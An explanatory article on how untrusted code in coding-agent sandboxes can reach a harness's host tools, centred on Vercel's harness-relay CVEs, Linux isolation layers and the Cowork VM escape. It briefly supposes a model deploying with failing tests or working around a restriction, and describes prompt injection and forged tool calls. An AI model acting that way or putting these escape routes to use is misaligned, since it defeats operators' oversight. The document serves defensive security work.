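# Coding-agent sandboxes: how untrusted code inside them can reach the agent's harness and tools

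## The agent, its harness, its sandbox and the code that runs there

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads a repository, edits files, runs commands, reads the output, and continues until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. The model itself only takes in text and returns text. Some of the text it returns is a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command". Other software carries out the call and returns the result to the model.

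The harness is the software that assembles the text the model receives, passes on tool calls, applies permissions and keeps the session going from one turn to the next. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses. A company can also build a harness into its own product. OpenAI's *Codex as a platform* describes a setup in which the harness handles the agent loop, the conversation state and the tool interaction, while the product keeps its own dashboard, records and controls.

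An agent's commands can do damage, so operators usually run them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The host is the machine or process outside the sandbox that holds the application and its secrets. A useful agent often needs something from the host, such as a customer record or a deployment, and the harness passes those requests from the sandbox to the host. An attacker inside the sandbox can therefore reach the host's data and functions either by breaking out of the sandbox or by getting the harness to pass on a request, which requires no flaw in the sandbox.

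### One request, from prompt to tool result

A hypothetical service repairs failing tests in strangers' repositories. A customer submits a repository and the number of an issue that describes the failure. The service gives its agent two custom tools: `readIssue`, which fetches the text of an issue, and `deployPreview`, which publishes the repaired branch at a temporary address where the customer can try it. Both tools need the service's credentials. This setup is similar to one in *AI SDK 7*, a release post by the web-hosting company Vercel, which shows an agent with tools that read GitHub issues and pull requests.

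A typical job goes as follows.

1. The service's server creates a sandbox, copies the repository into it, opens a session with the harness and sends the prompt.
2. The harness adds its instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model.
3. The model returns a call to `readIssue`. This tool belongs to the application, so the harness forwards the call to the host. A function there fetches the issue with the service's token and returns the text alone.
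4. The harness adds that text to the conversation and calls the model again. Now the model asks for a shell command that installs the project's dependencies and runs its tests. The command runs in the sandbox, and its output goes back to the model.
5. The model edits a source file and reruns the tests until they pass.
6. The model calls `deployPreview`. The host publishes the branch with the service's hosting credentials and returns the address, which the model includes in its closing message.

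In step 4, untrusted code runs with the few permissions the sandbox allows, while in steps 3 and 6 the service's own code runs with the service's credentials. The two are connected by the path that forwards tool calls, and the design relies on the assumption that only the model's calls use that path.

### Vercel's harness packages

The AI SDK is Vercel's TypeScript library for building applications on language models. In June 2026 Vercel added HarnessAgent, an interface for running other developers' harnesses from the library. Vercel's weekly digest *June 5, 2026* (2026) lists it among the news of 5–12 June. According to Vercel's announcement, *Program Claude Code, Codex, Pi and other agent harnesses with AI SDK*, it was released on the library's preview channel with adapters for Claude Code, Codex and Pi, a smaller open-source coding agent. The announcement's sample prompt asks the agent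 to check the test failures and fix the production code, which is much the same job as the test-repair service's. *Deep Agents and OpenCode are now available in the AI SDK Harness* (Lekhi and Arntz, 2026) announced adapters for those two harnesses on 25 June. Vercel's *June 19, 2026* (2026), which covers the launch of AI SDK 7, puts the library's downloads at over 16 million a week, but that figure is for the entire SDK, and most of those users have presumably never used a harness package. Vercel still labels the harness packages experimental.

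The selling point is that a developer can swap one harness for another without rewriting the application. AI SDK's *Overview* sets out four pieces that make this possible:

- **HarnessAgent** is the object that application code calls. It holds configuration and no live state, and it returns results in the same form as an ordinary model call in the SDK.
- **The harness adapter** is the package that connects HarnessAgent to one particular agent runtime, such as Codex.
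- **The sandbox provider** supplies the isolated filesystem and process environment. Vercel sells one, Vercel Sandbox, and developers can plug in others.
- **The session** is the live run: the runtime, the sandbox, the working directory, the conversation history and any approvals still pending.

An ordinary model call keeps no state, so the application resends the whole conversation each time. In a harness session, according to AI SDK's *HarnessAgent*, the runtime keeps the history and the application sends only the newest message. The application can also detach from the session and return later while the sandbox stays up. With the adapters for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, a turn that has started continues in the sandbox by default even if the host process exits permanently, until the turn ends or the sandbox stops. In the test-repair service, a background process started by an install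 script on Monday may therefore still be running when the customer sends a follow-up on Tuesday.

The tools come from three places, which AI SDK's *Tools* calls tool surfaces.

| Tool surface | What carries out the call | In the test-repair service |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | The harness runtime | Reading and editing files, running shell commands |
| Host-executed tools | The application's own process on the host | `readIssue` and `deployPreview` |
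| MCP tools | An MCP server, started locally or reached over the network | None |

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Whether a given server can act outside the sandbox depends on where the developer runs it and which credentials it holds.

Vercel lets developers attach private context to tools that run on the host, such as the account on which `deployPreview` should act. The host supplies that value when the tool runs, so the model doesn't have to. According to the AI SDK documentation, this context stays on the host, and if validation fails, the runtime gets a deliberately vague error that hides both the values and their format from the model. TanStack, a rival toolkit, has a similar design. It runs each tool on the developer's server, with the server's secrets, and sends only the result back into the sandbox.

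This keeps the key secret but does much less to control how it is used. Anyone who can get a `deployPreview` request accepted can get a deployment without seeing the key.

### Where the runtime runs

HarnessAgent looks the same to the application whichever adapter sits behind it, but the adapters put the agent runtime in different places.

According to AI SDK's *Pi*, the Pi runtime runs on the host, in the application's Node.js process, and uses the sandbox as a remote filesystem and shell. It installs nothing in the sandbox that communicates with the host, needs no open port there, and keeps no session data there. When the model calls `deployPreview`, the host process receives the model's reply and runs the function itself, without involving the sandbox.

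Codex runs in the sandbox. The adapter starts a second program beside it, the bridge, which connects the runtime to the application. AI SDK's *Codex* specifies a sandbox with at least one exposed port, through which the bridge and the host maintain a WebSocket, a two-way network connection. A call to `deployPreview` now takes a longer route. The model's reply reaches the runtime inside the sandbox. The runtime passes the call to the tool relay, the part of the bridge that forwards requests for host-executed tools, and the bridge sends it over the WebSocket. The host runs the function and returns the result by the same route. AI SDK's *Claude Code* describes the same pattern for its adapter, and AI SDK's *OpenCode* describes an adapter that also starts an OpenCode server in the sandbox.

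The connection between bridge and host is authenticated by a token, by default a random 32-byte value that is practically impossible to guess. But the connection carries whatever the bridge sends, so the host can't use the token to determine which process in the sandbox first requested a given tool. Only something inside the sandbox can identify that process, and in this placement the bridge, the runtime, the package installer and the stranger's tests all run there together.

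Vercel announced in June that every harness runs the agent in a sandboxed workspace, "keeping the host environment safe". In its AI SDK overview, Vercel more accurately says that execution environments differ by adapter, and advises developers to check the runtime's location and the security guidance before use. The announcement's description is true of Pi only in the sense that Pi's commands and file edits happen in a sandbox, since Pi itself runs outside it.

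Vercel's engineers seem to prefer placing the runtime on the host. In *How does the harness thing work?*, a forum answer that paraphrases the project's architecture document, Claude Opus 4.7 describes host-driven adapters as the preferred form and the bridge as the fallback for runtimes that need a local filesystem, local process state or a home directory of their own. The answer deserves only moderate trust because it also claims that a harness always runs inside a sandbox, which the Pi page contradicts. With the runtime on the host, hostile code in the sandbox can't reach a relay, so it has no local program through which to request a deployment. It can still print misleading output for the model to read.

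The drawback is that the runtime now sits next to the secrets. An extension loaded into Pi through the adapter runs in the host process with access to the host's environment, so the AI SDK page tells developers to pass only extensions they trust. A bug in the runtime could also harm the host directly, whereas a sandbox around the runtime might contain the damage. earendil-works, the project behind Pi, acknowledges that Pi has no built-in permission system for files, processes, network or credentials. It suggests that users either keep Pi on the host and run its tools in a small virtual machine, or put all of Pi in a container.

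Other vendors also differ on whether to run the harness inside the sandbox. *Agents SDK TypeScript Goes Sandbox-Native* (Vaughan, 2026) describes OpenAI's Agents SDK as keeping model calls, tool dispatch and approvals on trusted infrastructure, while file operations and shell commands run in separate compute. TanStack starts the OpenCode server inside the sandbox, much as Vercel does. One Cloudflare product comparison includes both arrangements, with Codex in a Linux container and Nanocode, an early-stage harness, in its own host. Developers who choose a harness by name may well be choosing a security boundary too, without noticing.

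### How a stranger's code comes to run

Untrusted code is unvetted code that runs in the sandbox. In the test-repair service, it starts running by several routes within about the first minute of every job.

Tests are the clearest example. Running a test means running whatever its author wrote, including the setup files that a test framework loads before the first test starts. This service exists to run tests written by strangers.

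Dependencies can also bring in untrusted code. A modest JavaScript project can pull in hundreds of packages, most of them required by other packages, and an attacker who controls one of them gets code into every project that installs it. The customer may not know about it. The code often runs before the tests do, because package managers can run install hooks, which are commands that a package declares to run during installation. Build scripts can likewise run code when the project is compiled. *CVE-2026-64650*, from the security company Rapid7, gives the same examples: a malicious dependency, a build script or a lifecycle hook.

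Untrusted code can also get in, less obviously, through software the service itself installs. To save time, the AI SDK lets a developer install software once, take a snapshot of the sandbox and start later sessions from it. A bad package in that snapshot would be present in every one of those sessions, whichever repository the customer sent.

Untrusted code can also reach the harness through its configuration, because a repository can contain settings and hooks that a coding agent loads when it starts. For security reasons, Vercel's Claude Code adapter does not read project-level configuration or hooks. As a result, according to AI SDK, Claude Code also does not load the project's skills or its AGENTS.md file, where many teams keep their instructions for agents.

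None of these routes requires the model to make a mistake. A model that runs the test suite is doing what the customer asked, and a person who approves the test command approves all the code in the tests without reading it. An operator of such a service should assume that hostile code will eventually run in the sandbox, and plan for what that code can reach.

### Hostile text, a wayward model and hostile code

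Suppose `deployPreview` publishes something it should not have. This could have happened in three different ways, and a defence against one may not protect against the others.

An attacker may put a sentence in an issue telling the agent to deploy a different branch, and the model may follow it when `readIssue` returns the text. This is prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The resulting call is technically genuine because the model made it, the harness forwarded it by the proper route, and it appears in the session's record. Training the model to ignore such instructions can help, as can having a person review each deployment.

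There may also be no attacker. A model that cannot get the tests to pass might deploy anyway, or look for a way around a restriction so that it can finish its task. The model again issues the call itself, and the fault lies in what it was trying to do.

Hostile code can call the agent's tools without involving the model. For example, a package's install hook can find the tool relay running in the same sandbox and send it a request for `deployPreview`. If the relay accepts the request, the host deploys, even if the model is well behaved and is just waiting for the installation to finish. Safety training can't prevent this because the request never passes through the model.

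Two flaws in Vercel's adapters opened this last route. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the one in the Codex adapter. *CVE-2026-64651*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) dated 20 July 2026, describes its counterpart in the OpenCode adapter. In both, the relay accepted requests from processes it should have rejected, so untrusted code could invoke any tool the host had exposed without a matching tool call from the model. Rapid7 says an attack on the Codex adapter required a Linux environment, an active session with at least one host-provided tool, and untrusted code running in the sandbox. The test-repair service would have met all three conditions in normal use if it ran an unpatched version of that adapter.

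These cases can overlap. Injected text can lead a model to write and run a script that is then hostile code like any other, and a model acting on its own could do the same. A relay that accepts only the runtime's real tool calls blocks requests from such a script regardless of its origin, but it still forwards a bad call that the model makes in the normal way.

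## What a Linux sandbox separates and what it leaves shared

In the test-repair service, the install hook and the tool relay run in the same sandbox, and most sandboxes don't isolate them from each other. Linux has no single sandbox feature, so developers combine several mechanisms. Most of these separate a group of processes from the rest of the system but let processes within the group interact.

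### Namespaces

Programs reach files, memory and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine would otherwise share. Four kinds of namespace matter for coding agents.

A user namespace gives a group of processes its own numbering of user accounts. A process can be root (the administrator account) inside the namespace while the kernel treats it as an ordinary user elsewhere on the machine. Sandboxing tools rely on this because creating the other namespaces normally takes administrator rights, and a user namespace grants those rights over the new namespaces only. User namespaces also expose parts of the kernel that ordinary users otherwise can't reach, and some of those parts have had serious bugs. Ubuntu has restricted user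 namespaces by default since version 24.04. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that an administrator has to add an exemption on such systems before bubblewrap, a common sandboxing tool, will work. Two processes under the same account in one user namespace have equal rights, and the kernel generally lets either stop the other or read its private files.

A mount namespace gives a group of processes its own arrangement of directories. The sandbox's builder can leave some directories out, so that they don't exist for the processes inside, and make others read-only. The workspace has to be writable for the agent to work, so an install script can change any file there that a later process will read.

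A process ID (PID) namespace gives the group its own process list, so programs inside can't list the host's processes or send them signals. Linux publishes this list as files in a directory called `/proc`. The builder also has to supply a fresh `/proc`, because the old one would still expose information about outside processes. Processes in the same namespace can still see each other, usually along with the command line that started each one. If they run under the same account, they can normally also use `/proc` to read the environment variables each started with, which often contain secrets passed by developers.

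A network namespace gives the group its own network interfaces and ports. A new one contains only loopback, the interface that programs on one machine use to connect to each other, so programs inside can't reach the internet or a server on the host's loopback. They can still reach each other's servers, and local helper programs often listen on loopback because their developers think of it as private.

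A network namespace doesn't block every connection. A Unix socket is a connection point that usually appears as a file. A process with permission to use that file can connect through it from any network namespace, even if the file's directory is read-only.

None of these cover environment variables. A new process starts with a copy of its parent's variables unless the parent clears them, so a build script can inherit an API key that only the harness needs.

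Namespaces are divisions within a single kernel, the host's, so a bug that lets a process take over that kernel defeats all of them.

### Bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock

Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces and starts another program in them. It begins with an empty filesystem and adds the directories its caller lists, each read-only or writable. It has no policy of its own, so two products built on it can protect different things. Processes started from one bubblewrap call share its namespaces, and therefore the same loopback interface and process list. A second call can create a second set of namespaces, so a product's developers can also use bubblewrap to separate processes from each other with little overhead.

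Seccomp runs a filter in the kernel each time a process makes a system call. The filter can allow the call, refuse it or kill the process. It can read the call's number and numeric arguments, but it can't follow a pointer to text such as a file path. It can therefore block the creation of all Unix sockets, but it can't allow connections to one socket file while blocking connections to another. Seccomp's main benefit is that it exposes less of the host's kernel to attack. It doesn't better protect two processes under the same filter from each other, since a hostile one can still do harm with ordinary calls that open files and connect to ports.

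A related setting, the no-new-privileges flag, prevents a process and its descendants from gaining rights by starting programs such as `sudo`, which run with more rights than the user who starts them. Once set, the flag cannot be removed. An ordinary user must set it before installing a seccomp filter, because otherwise the user could start a privileged program under a filter that makes its safety checks fail. The flag does not remove rights that a process already has or prevent it from gaining rights through a kernel bug.

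Landlock lets a process without administrator rights give up access to chosen files and, on newer kernels, to network ports. The process's children inherit these restrictions. Each process can add its own restrictions, so Landlock can separate two processes in one sandbox, but only if a developer writes different rules for them. It too depends on the host's kernel, and it leaves the account, the environment and the rest of `/proc` mostly unchanged.

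Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that Codex's Linux sandbox uses its own built-in copy of bubblewrap, with Landlock as a legacy fallback. Codex mounts the entire filesystem read-only except for the directories the agent may write to, and runs commands in separate user, process and network namespaces.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

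A container combines namespaces, a packaged filesystem, limits on memory and processor time, and usually a seccomp filter. Docker is the best-known tool for running containers. Containers use the host's kernel, so an attacker who can trigger a kernel bug from inside one may gain control of the host. Processes in the same container ordinarily share a process list and a loopback interface, and often a user account. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on clusters of machines, separate containers in the same pod also share a loopback interface.

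gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that carries out much of what the Linux kernel does, so the sandboxed code's system calls go to gVisor, which makes a narrower set of calls to the host. That costs some speed and some compatibility. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for the code that its claude.ai chat service runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. An attacker there needs a flaw in gVisor or in something around it, and a bug in Linux alone will often not be enough. Everything in one gVisor container still gets the same process list and loopback, now supplied by gVisor.

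A microVM is a small virtual machine, or guest, with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives it simulated hardware. Amazon's Firecracker is a common choice. Code that takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest. To get further, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or something the host has shared with the guest. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation of the options it lists for Claude Code. Processes inside the microVM still share the same things as processes on any other Linux computer.

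### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's Linux sandbox uses most of these parts on a developer's own machine. Anthropic added it because users had stopped paying attention to permission prompts, approving about 93% of them. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

The harness runs outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. It starts each shell command in bubblewrap, and the limits also apply to every process the command starts. By default, a command can write only to the working directory and its subdirectories, but it can read nearly every file on the computer, including `~/.aws/credentials` and the SSH keys in `~/.ssh`. Anthropic tells users to add their own blocks for such directories.

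Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, says that a compromised Claude Code can't steal a user's SSH keys. Under the default read rules, a hostile package can read the keys, but it can't send them anywhere unless a permitted address will accept them. Only the network rules therefore prevent the theft, unless the user has also blocked access to the key files.

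Commands in the sandbox can't use the host's network interfaces and can reach the network only through a Unix socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. `socat`, a small relay program, carries their traffic to the proxy, which checks each requested hostname against a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty, and Claude Code prompts the user when a command needs a new domain. Since the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, a hostile program can sometimes reach a different server from the one it named.

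On Linux, a seccomp filter that blocks other Unix sockets is optional. Without it, a sandboxed command may be able to get around the network restriction by connecting to a local service through its socket file. Docker's control socket is the worst example, since access to it amounts to control of the host. A less obvious example is WSL2, the Linux environment in which Claude Code runs on Windows. WSL2 launches Windows programs by sending a request over a Unix socket, so a sandboxed command could start a program outside the sandbox unless the sandbox blocks that socket. Developers who have the sandbox turned on can therefore have rather different protection, depending on whether the filter is installed.

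Commands also inherit the harness's environment variables, credentials included. An optional setting strips those for Anthropic and for cloud providers.

If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. By default, this request goes through the normal permission rules and needs the user's approval, and an administrator can turn the option off. The harness controls whether the command runs outside, and it has full rights that it can be manipulated into using. Anthropic acknowledges that a command can run without the sandbox because of a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user who clicks to approve it.

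Several other parts of a session run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead, while hooks and locally started MCP servers run directly on the host. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation described the sandbox as covering only Bash commands. A later version adds PowerShell and a tool called Monitor, but hooks and MCP servers are still outside. The sandbox therefore largely confines a malicious package to the project directory if the agent installs it with a sandboxed command, but not if a developer's MCP server loads it.

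For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separately available sandbox runtime, which wraps a process in the same kind of bubblewrap isolation. The limits then also cover hooks, file tools and MCP servers. This protects the host better but removes the separation between the harness and the commands it runs. When each command has its own sandbox, an install hook can't see the harness in its process list or reach a harness server on its loopback interface. If one sandbox holds everything, the install hook shares both the process list and the loopback interface with the harness.

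An operator can have both by keeping the command sandbox on inside the container, as Anthropic also suggests. This works less well in an unprivileged container, the most common kind, because bubblewrap can't mount a fresh `/proc` there. Claude Code offers a weaker mode that reuses the container's existing `/proc`, but commands can then read information about processes outside their own sandbox. Anthropic advises using this mode only where the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs. That advice is reasonable for protecting the host, but it doesn't help protect the harness, because the outer container puts no boundary between the harness and the command.

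### What eleven coding agents do

Claude Code has more isolation than most of its competitors. Barbaste and colleagues compared July 2026 releases, except for Claude Code, for which they used source code that had leaked in March.

| Isolation | Agents | What the developers provide |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in operating-system sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI | Separate versions for Linux, macOS and Windows |
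| Optional operating-system sandbox | Claude Code | The sandbox runtime, which a user has to turn on |
| Containers or other outside environments | OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes | Docker and alternatives; Hermes has six interchangeable backends |
| No operating-system sandbox | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi | Permission rules or confirmation prompts in most cases; Pi leaves isolation to extensions |

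OpenCode's source code uses the word "sandbox" for a git worktree, which is a second checkout of a repository in its own directory. Mistral Vibe also offers worktrees. A worktree keeps one set of edits apart from another, but it doesn't restrict what a process can read or where it can connect.

OpenCode instead parses each shell command before running it, works out which files the command names, and asks the user if any are outside the project. That can catch a deletion in the wrong directory, but it can't reveal what a test suite will do once it starts. When Vercel's harness package runs OpenCode in a sandbox, OpenCode adds no operating-system boundary of its own between its server and the commands it launches.

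Barbaste and colleagues first thought that larger codebases tended to have sandboxes, because the two largest systems in their April edition were the only two with sandboxes on all three operating systems. Hermes, which they added later, doesn't fit this pattern, since it is one of the largest of the eleven systems but has no operating-system isolation. A native sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, and some developers have decided not to write one. Pi's developers consider the omission a safety measure because, they say, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The optional socket filter supports their point about partial sandboxes, but a user who runs Pi without adding anything has no security boundary.

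The table may already be out of date for Google, which stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumers in June 2026 and is moving users to Antigravity CLI. Google doesn't publish Antigravity CLI's source, so outsiders can't read the code to check whether the sandbox was carried over unchanged.

### A virtual machine with the host's files inside

Putting everything in a virtual machine is an obvious answer to containers that can be escaped through kernel bugs and to agents that have no sandbox at all. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, did this. Its local version runs commands in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the machine had its own kernel, filesystem and process table. The user's chosen folder and a settings folder were available inside it, and "nothing else on the host is visible".

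On 23 July the security company Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an escape from the virtual machine in the Mac version of Cowork. According to The Hacker News, Cowork gave the virtual machine write access to the Mac's entire filesystem, and the guest's kernel hid that filesystem from every user except root. A recently disclosed bug in the kernel let an ordinary guest user become root. The agent could then read and change whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people were running local sessions.

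Cowork itself gave the guest a way to reach the Mac's files and relied on the guest's kernel, the weaker of its two boundaries, to keep the agent from using it, so none of this required a flaw in the hypervisor. Anthropic's description in May was correct for the ordinary account the agent used but wrong for root. Anthropic had foreseen the possibility, since the same article noted that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive an attacker who gained root in the guest.

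Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The newest version of Cowork runs tasks in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that people who choose local sessions remain exposed unless they harden the configuration themselves. Anthropic now says Cowork runs code and shell commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Work on local files still needs the desktop app to be open and connected, so the cloud agent presumably reaches those files through a program on the user's machine that carries out its requests. That is safer than a shared disk if the program checks the requests properly.

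Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Accomplish AI, argued that patching the guest's kernel wouldn't be a lasting fix, because another bug of the same type will follow. "You're structurally one bug behind, all the time," he told The Hacker News. His company recommends sharing only the folders the user connected, or at least making the share read-only. Limiting the folders is much better, since a read-only share would still let an attacker copy the SSH keys. If only the connected folders are shared, an attacker who exploits the next kernel bug would get root in a guest that contains little besides those folders.

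Accomplish AI also recommends disabling user namespaces for ordinary users, because they made the vulnerable kernel code reachable. This is sound for a guest that runs one program. But if a guest runs a harness beside untrusted code, disabling them makes it harder to keep the two apart, because bubblewrap, one of the easier ways to do so, normally depends on user namespaces.

### Isolating processes from each other

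If the test-repair service runs its sandbox in a microVM that shares nothing from the host, a test that exploits the kernel gains control of only a disposable machine. But the install hook and the tool relay both run inside the microVM, so a relay that accepts the hook's forged requests still passes them to the host, however strong the hypervisor is.

Most products isolate the sandbox from the host but don't isolate the processes inside it from one another. Isolating the processes is a separate task that requires reviewing what they share.

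| Shared within one sandbox | What a hostile process can do with it | What can separate it |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Stop another process, read its private files and sometimes its memory | A different account for each process |
| Process list in `/proc` | Find the harness and, under the same account, read its starting environment | A separate process namespace with a fresh `/proc` |
| Loopback network | Connect to any port where another process listens | A separate network namespace |
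| Workspace | Change files that another process will read or run | Read-only mounts or Landlock rules |
| Environment variables | Use a secret inherited from its parent | A cleared environment at launch |

One measure is rarely enough. If the operator runs the bridge under a separate account, the install hook loses access to the bridge's memory and environment but can still connect to it over loopback. A separate network namespace for commands blocks that connection but leaves the files shared. When Codex's own Linux sandbox is on, it covers several rows of the table at once because it gives each command new user, process and network namespaces.

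Installing dependencies makes this harder because the install command has to download packages. The quick way to allow that is to let the command use the outer sandbox's network, but then it can again reach that sandbox's loopback interface and everything listening there. Claude Code uses a network namespace with a single socket to a proxy, which allows the download without exposing the outer loopback, but somebody has to build and maintain the proxy.

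An operator can avoid much of the work by running the runtime outside the sandbox, as Vercel's Pi adapter does, but this puts the runtime beside the host's secrets. If the runtime and the untrusted code share a sandbox with no boundary between them, the relay must identify the calling process itself, and `/proc` is one of the few sources of information it can use.

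## Telling a model's tool call from a forged one

Two of Vercel's adapters used `/proc` to decide which callers to trust. When a program in the sandbox asked the relay for a host-executed tool, the relay could look up that program's command line. If the command line contained the path of an approved helper, which any program in the sandbox could arrange, the relay accepted the request and the bridge sent it to the host.

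On 20 July 2026 GitHub published two entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws: CVE-2026-64650 for the `harness-codex` adapter and CVE-2026-64651 for `harness-opencode`. The flaws are nearly identical. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, the OpenCode relay looked for the path of a script called `host-tool-mcp.mjs`. The Codex relay looked for the path of a shim, a small program that stands in for the Codex command line. The OpenCode script's name suggests that it is an MCP server offering the host's tools to the runtime. If so, the runtime's own requests would come from that script, which would explain why Vercel's developers treated its path as a sign of a legitimate caller.

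### A check that any program could pass

An attack on the OpenCode adapter has the same three preconditions as one on the Codex adapter: Linux, an active session with a host-executed tool, and untrusted code in the sandbox. The Linux condition applies to the sandbox, because the relay runs there, so a developer using a Linux sandbox on a Mac was also exposed. An operator who runs only vetted code does not meet the third condition, but few teams have vetted all their dependencies.

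GitHub filed both flaws under CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization, in a public classification of programming mistakes. CWE-863 covers software that checks whether a caller may do something but gets the check wrong. Software with no such check falls under CWE-862. The relay fits CWE-863 because it did turn some callers away, but its check relied on the command line, which is chosen by whoever starts the process.

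NVD describes the `/proc` lookup as a fallback, so the relay presumably tried another way to authorize a request first. The records don't include Vercel's reason for adding the fallback, but it may have been timing. The runtime's request for a tool and the bridge's notice that the model has called that tool travel separately, so a relay that requires the notice will reject a legitimate call if the request arrives first.

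In the test-repair service, a hostile install hook would ask the relay to call `deployPreview` with input supplied by the hook. The relay would accept the request because the hook's command line contained an approved path. The host would then publish the branch, and the relay would return the address to the hook.

The hook chooses the input but can't change what the function does with it. If `deployPreview` takes a branch name, the hook could create a branch containing a phishing page and publish it at an address that belongs to the service. `readIssue` could return private issues if the service's token can read them and the function doesn't check that the issue belongs to the current job. The damage depends on the tools, and an agent with no sensitive tools gives the attacker nothing (The Hacker News, *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools*, 2026).

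Vercel's fix removes the fallback. The relay now accepts a request only if the bridge has detected the model calling the same tool with the same input. Each authorization works once and expires quickly.

The records also list two workarounds for operators who can't upgrade. One is to keep the harness away from untrusted repositories and dependencies, which isn't an option for the test-repair service because its work depends on them. The other is to give the agent only non-sensitive tools, which is practical for the service. It could fetch the issue before the session starts and put the text in the prompt, and it could publish the preview from ordinary application code after the session ends. The session would then have no host-executed tools, so the second precondition would not be met. However, the model could no longer look up a related issue during the session.

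### Conflicting records

Each CVE record consists of a written description and machine-readable data. Both records contain an error, but in different places.

| | CVE-2026-64650 | CVE-2026-64651 |
|---|---|---|
| Package in the description | `harness-opencode` (wrong) | `harness-opencode` |
| Package in the structured data | `harness-codex` | `harness-opencode` |
| Fixed version in the description | 1.0.29 | 1.0.28 |
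| Fixed version in the structured data | 1.0.29 | 1.0.29 (wrong) |

The description of the Codex flaw wrongly names the OpenCode package, although the same sentence describes the package as driving the Codex command line. The structured data, reproduced in Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026), has the right name. The record for the OpenCode flaw names the right package throughout but lists two different fixed versions, and both appear on the same page in Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026).

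The Hacker News answered both questions from the two GitHub advisories, which list the affected and patched versions. Vercel fixed `harness-codex` in 1.0.29 and `harness-opencode` in 1.0.28. The npm registry shows that Vercel released both versions on 10 July, ten days before the CVE records appeared. That was about a month after Vercel announced the Codex adapter and fifteen days after it announced the OpenCode adapter.

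The errors can mislead automated scanners. A scanner that takes the package name from the first description will miss a vulnerable copy of `harness-codex` 1.0.28 and may flag a patched copy of `harness-opencode` 1.0.28. By 5 August Vercel had released versions 1.0.60 and 1.0.59, so a team that installs current releases avoids the problem.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode* (2026), a database entry on the Codex flaw, copies the wrong package name and adds a claim of real-world exploitation, but gives no victim, date or source. The company published the entry and last updated it on 20 July, the day the CVE record came out, and left the field for exploit maturity undefined. Its entry on the other flaw, *PT-2026-61723 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode* (2026), does not report exploitation, although an attacker who could use one flaw could probably have used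 the other.

The Hacker News found that neither the advisories nor the CVE records address exploitation. The researchers who presented the flaws said they had sent working demonstrations to the vendors and had not published them. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a long technical blog post on these and related flaws, found no public evidence that attackers had used them. Positive Technologies' claim is therefore unconfirmed, and its lack of detail makes it look more like a mistake than new information. exploitDog lists an EPSS score of about 0.1% for the Codex flaw, lower than the scores of nearly all other flaws. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, so the score doesn't show whether anyone already has.

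Still, the absence of reports is weak evidence, because a forged call looks normal from the host. The log would show a `deployPreview` request from an authenticated session, followed by a successful deployment. To find a forgery, an operator would have to match every tool the host ran with a tool call the model had made. trackr.live recommends a similar search for Amazon's agent service and warns against checking only whether the model ran at some point in the session, because one genuine call early on will hide any number of later forgeries. For the test-repair service, it would be best to compare the host's log with the model provider's record of the model's replies, since code in the sandbox can't edit either.

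### Reading the severity score

GitHub scored both flaws 6.3 out of 10, a medium rating, using eleven components of version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists GitHub's score but has no assessment of its own.

| Component | Value | What it means for these flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | The attacker needs code in the sandbox |
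| Attack complexity | Low | The code has no further defence to get around |
| Attack requirements | None | GitHub treats Linux and a session with tools as normal conditions |
| Privileges required | None | The code needs no special rights |
| User interaction | None | Nobody has to click or approve anything |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | None | The relay gives away no data of its own |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | Low | The relay accepts requests it should refuse |
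| Availability, vulnerable system | None | The relay keeps working |
| Confidentiality, subsequent systems | High | A tool may return secrets that the host can read |
| Integrity, subsequent systems | High | A tool may deploy software or change cloud resources |
| Availability, subsequent systems | None | GitHub counts no loss of service |

CVSS 4.0 separates the system that contains the flaw from "subsequent" systems, meaning anything else an attack harms. The flaw here is in the relay, which holds little of value. An attacker who fools the relay gets the application on the host to look up a secret or publish a deployment, so nearly all the harm falls on the host and the cloud accounts whose credentials it holds. A successful attack may leave the sandbox undamaged.

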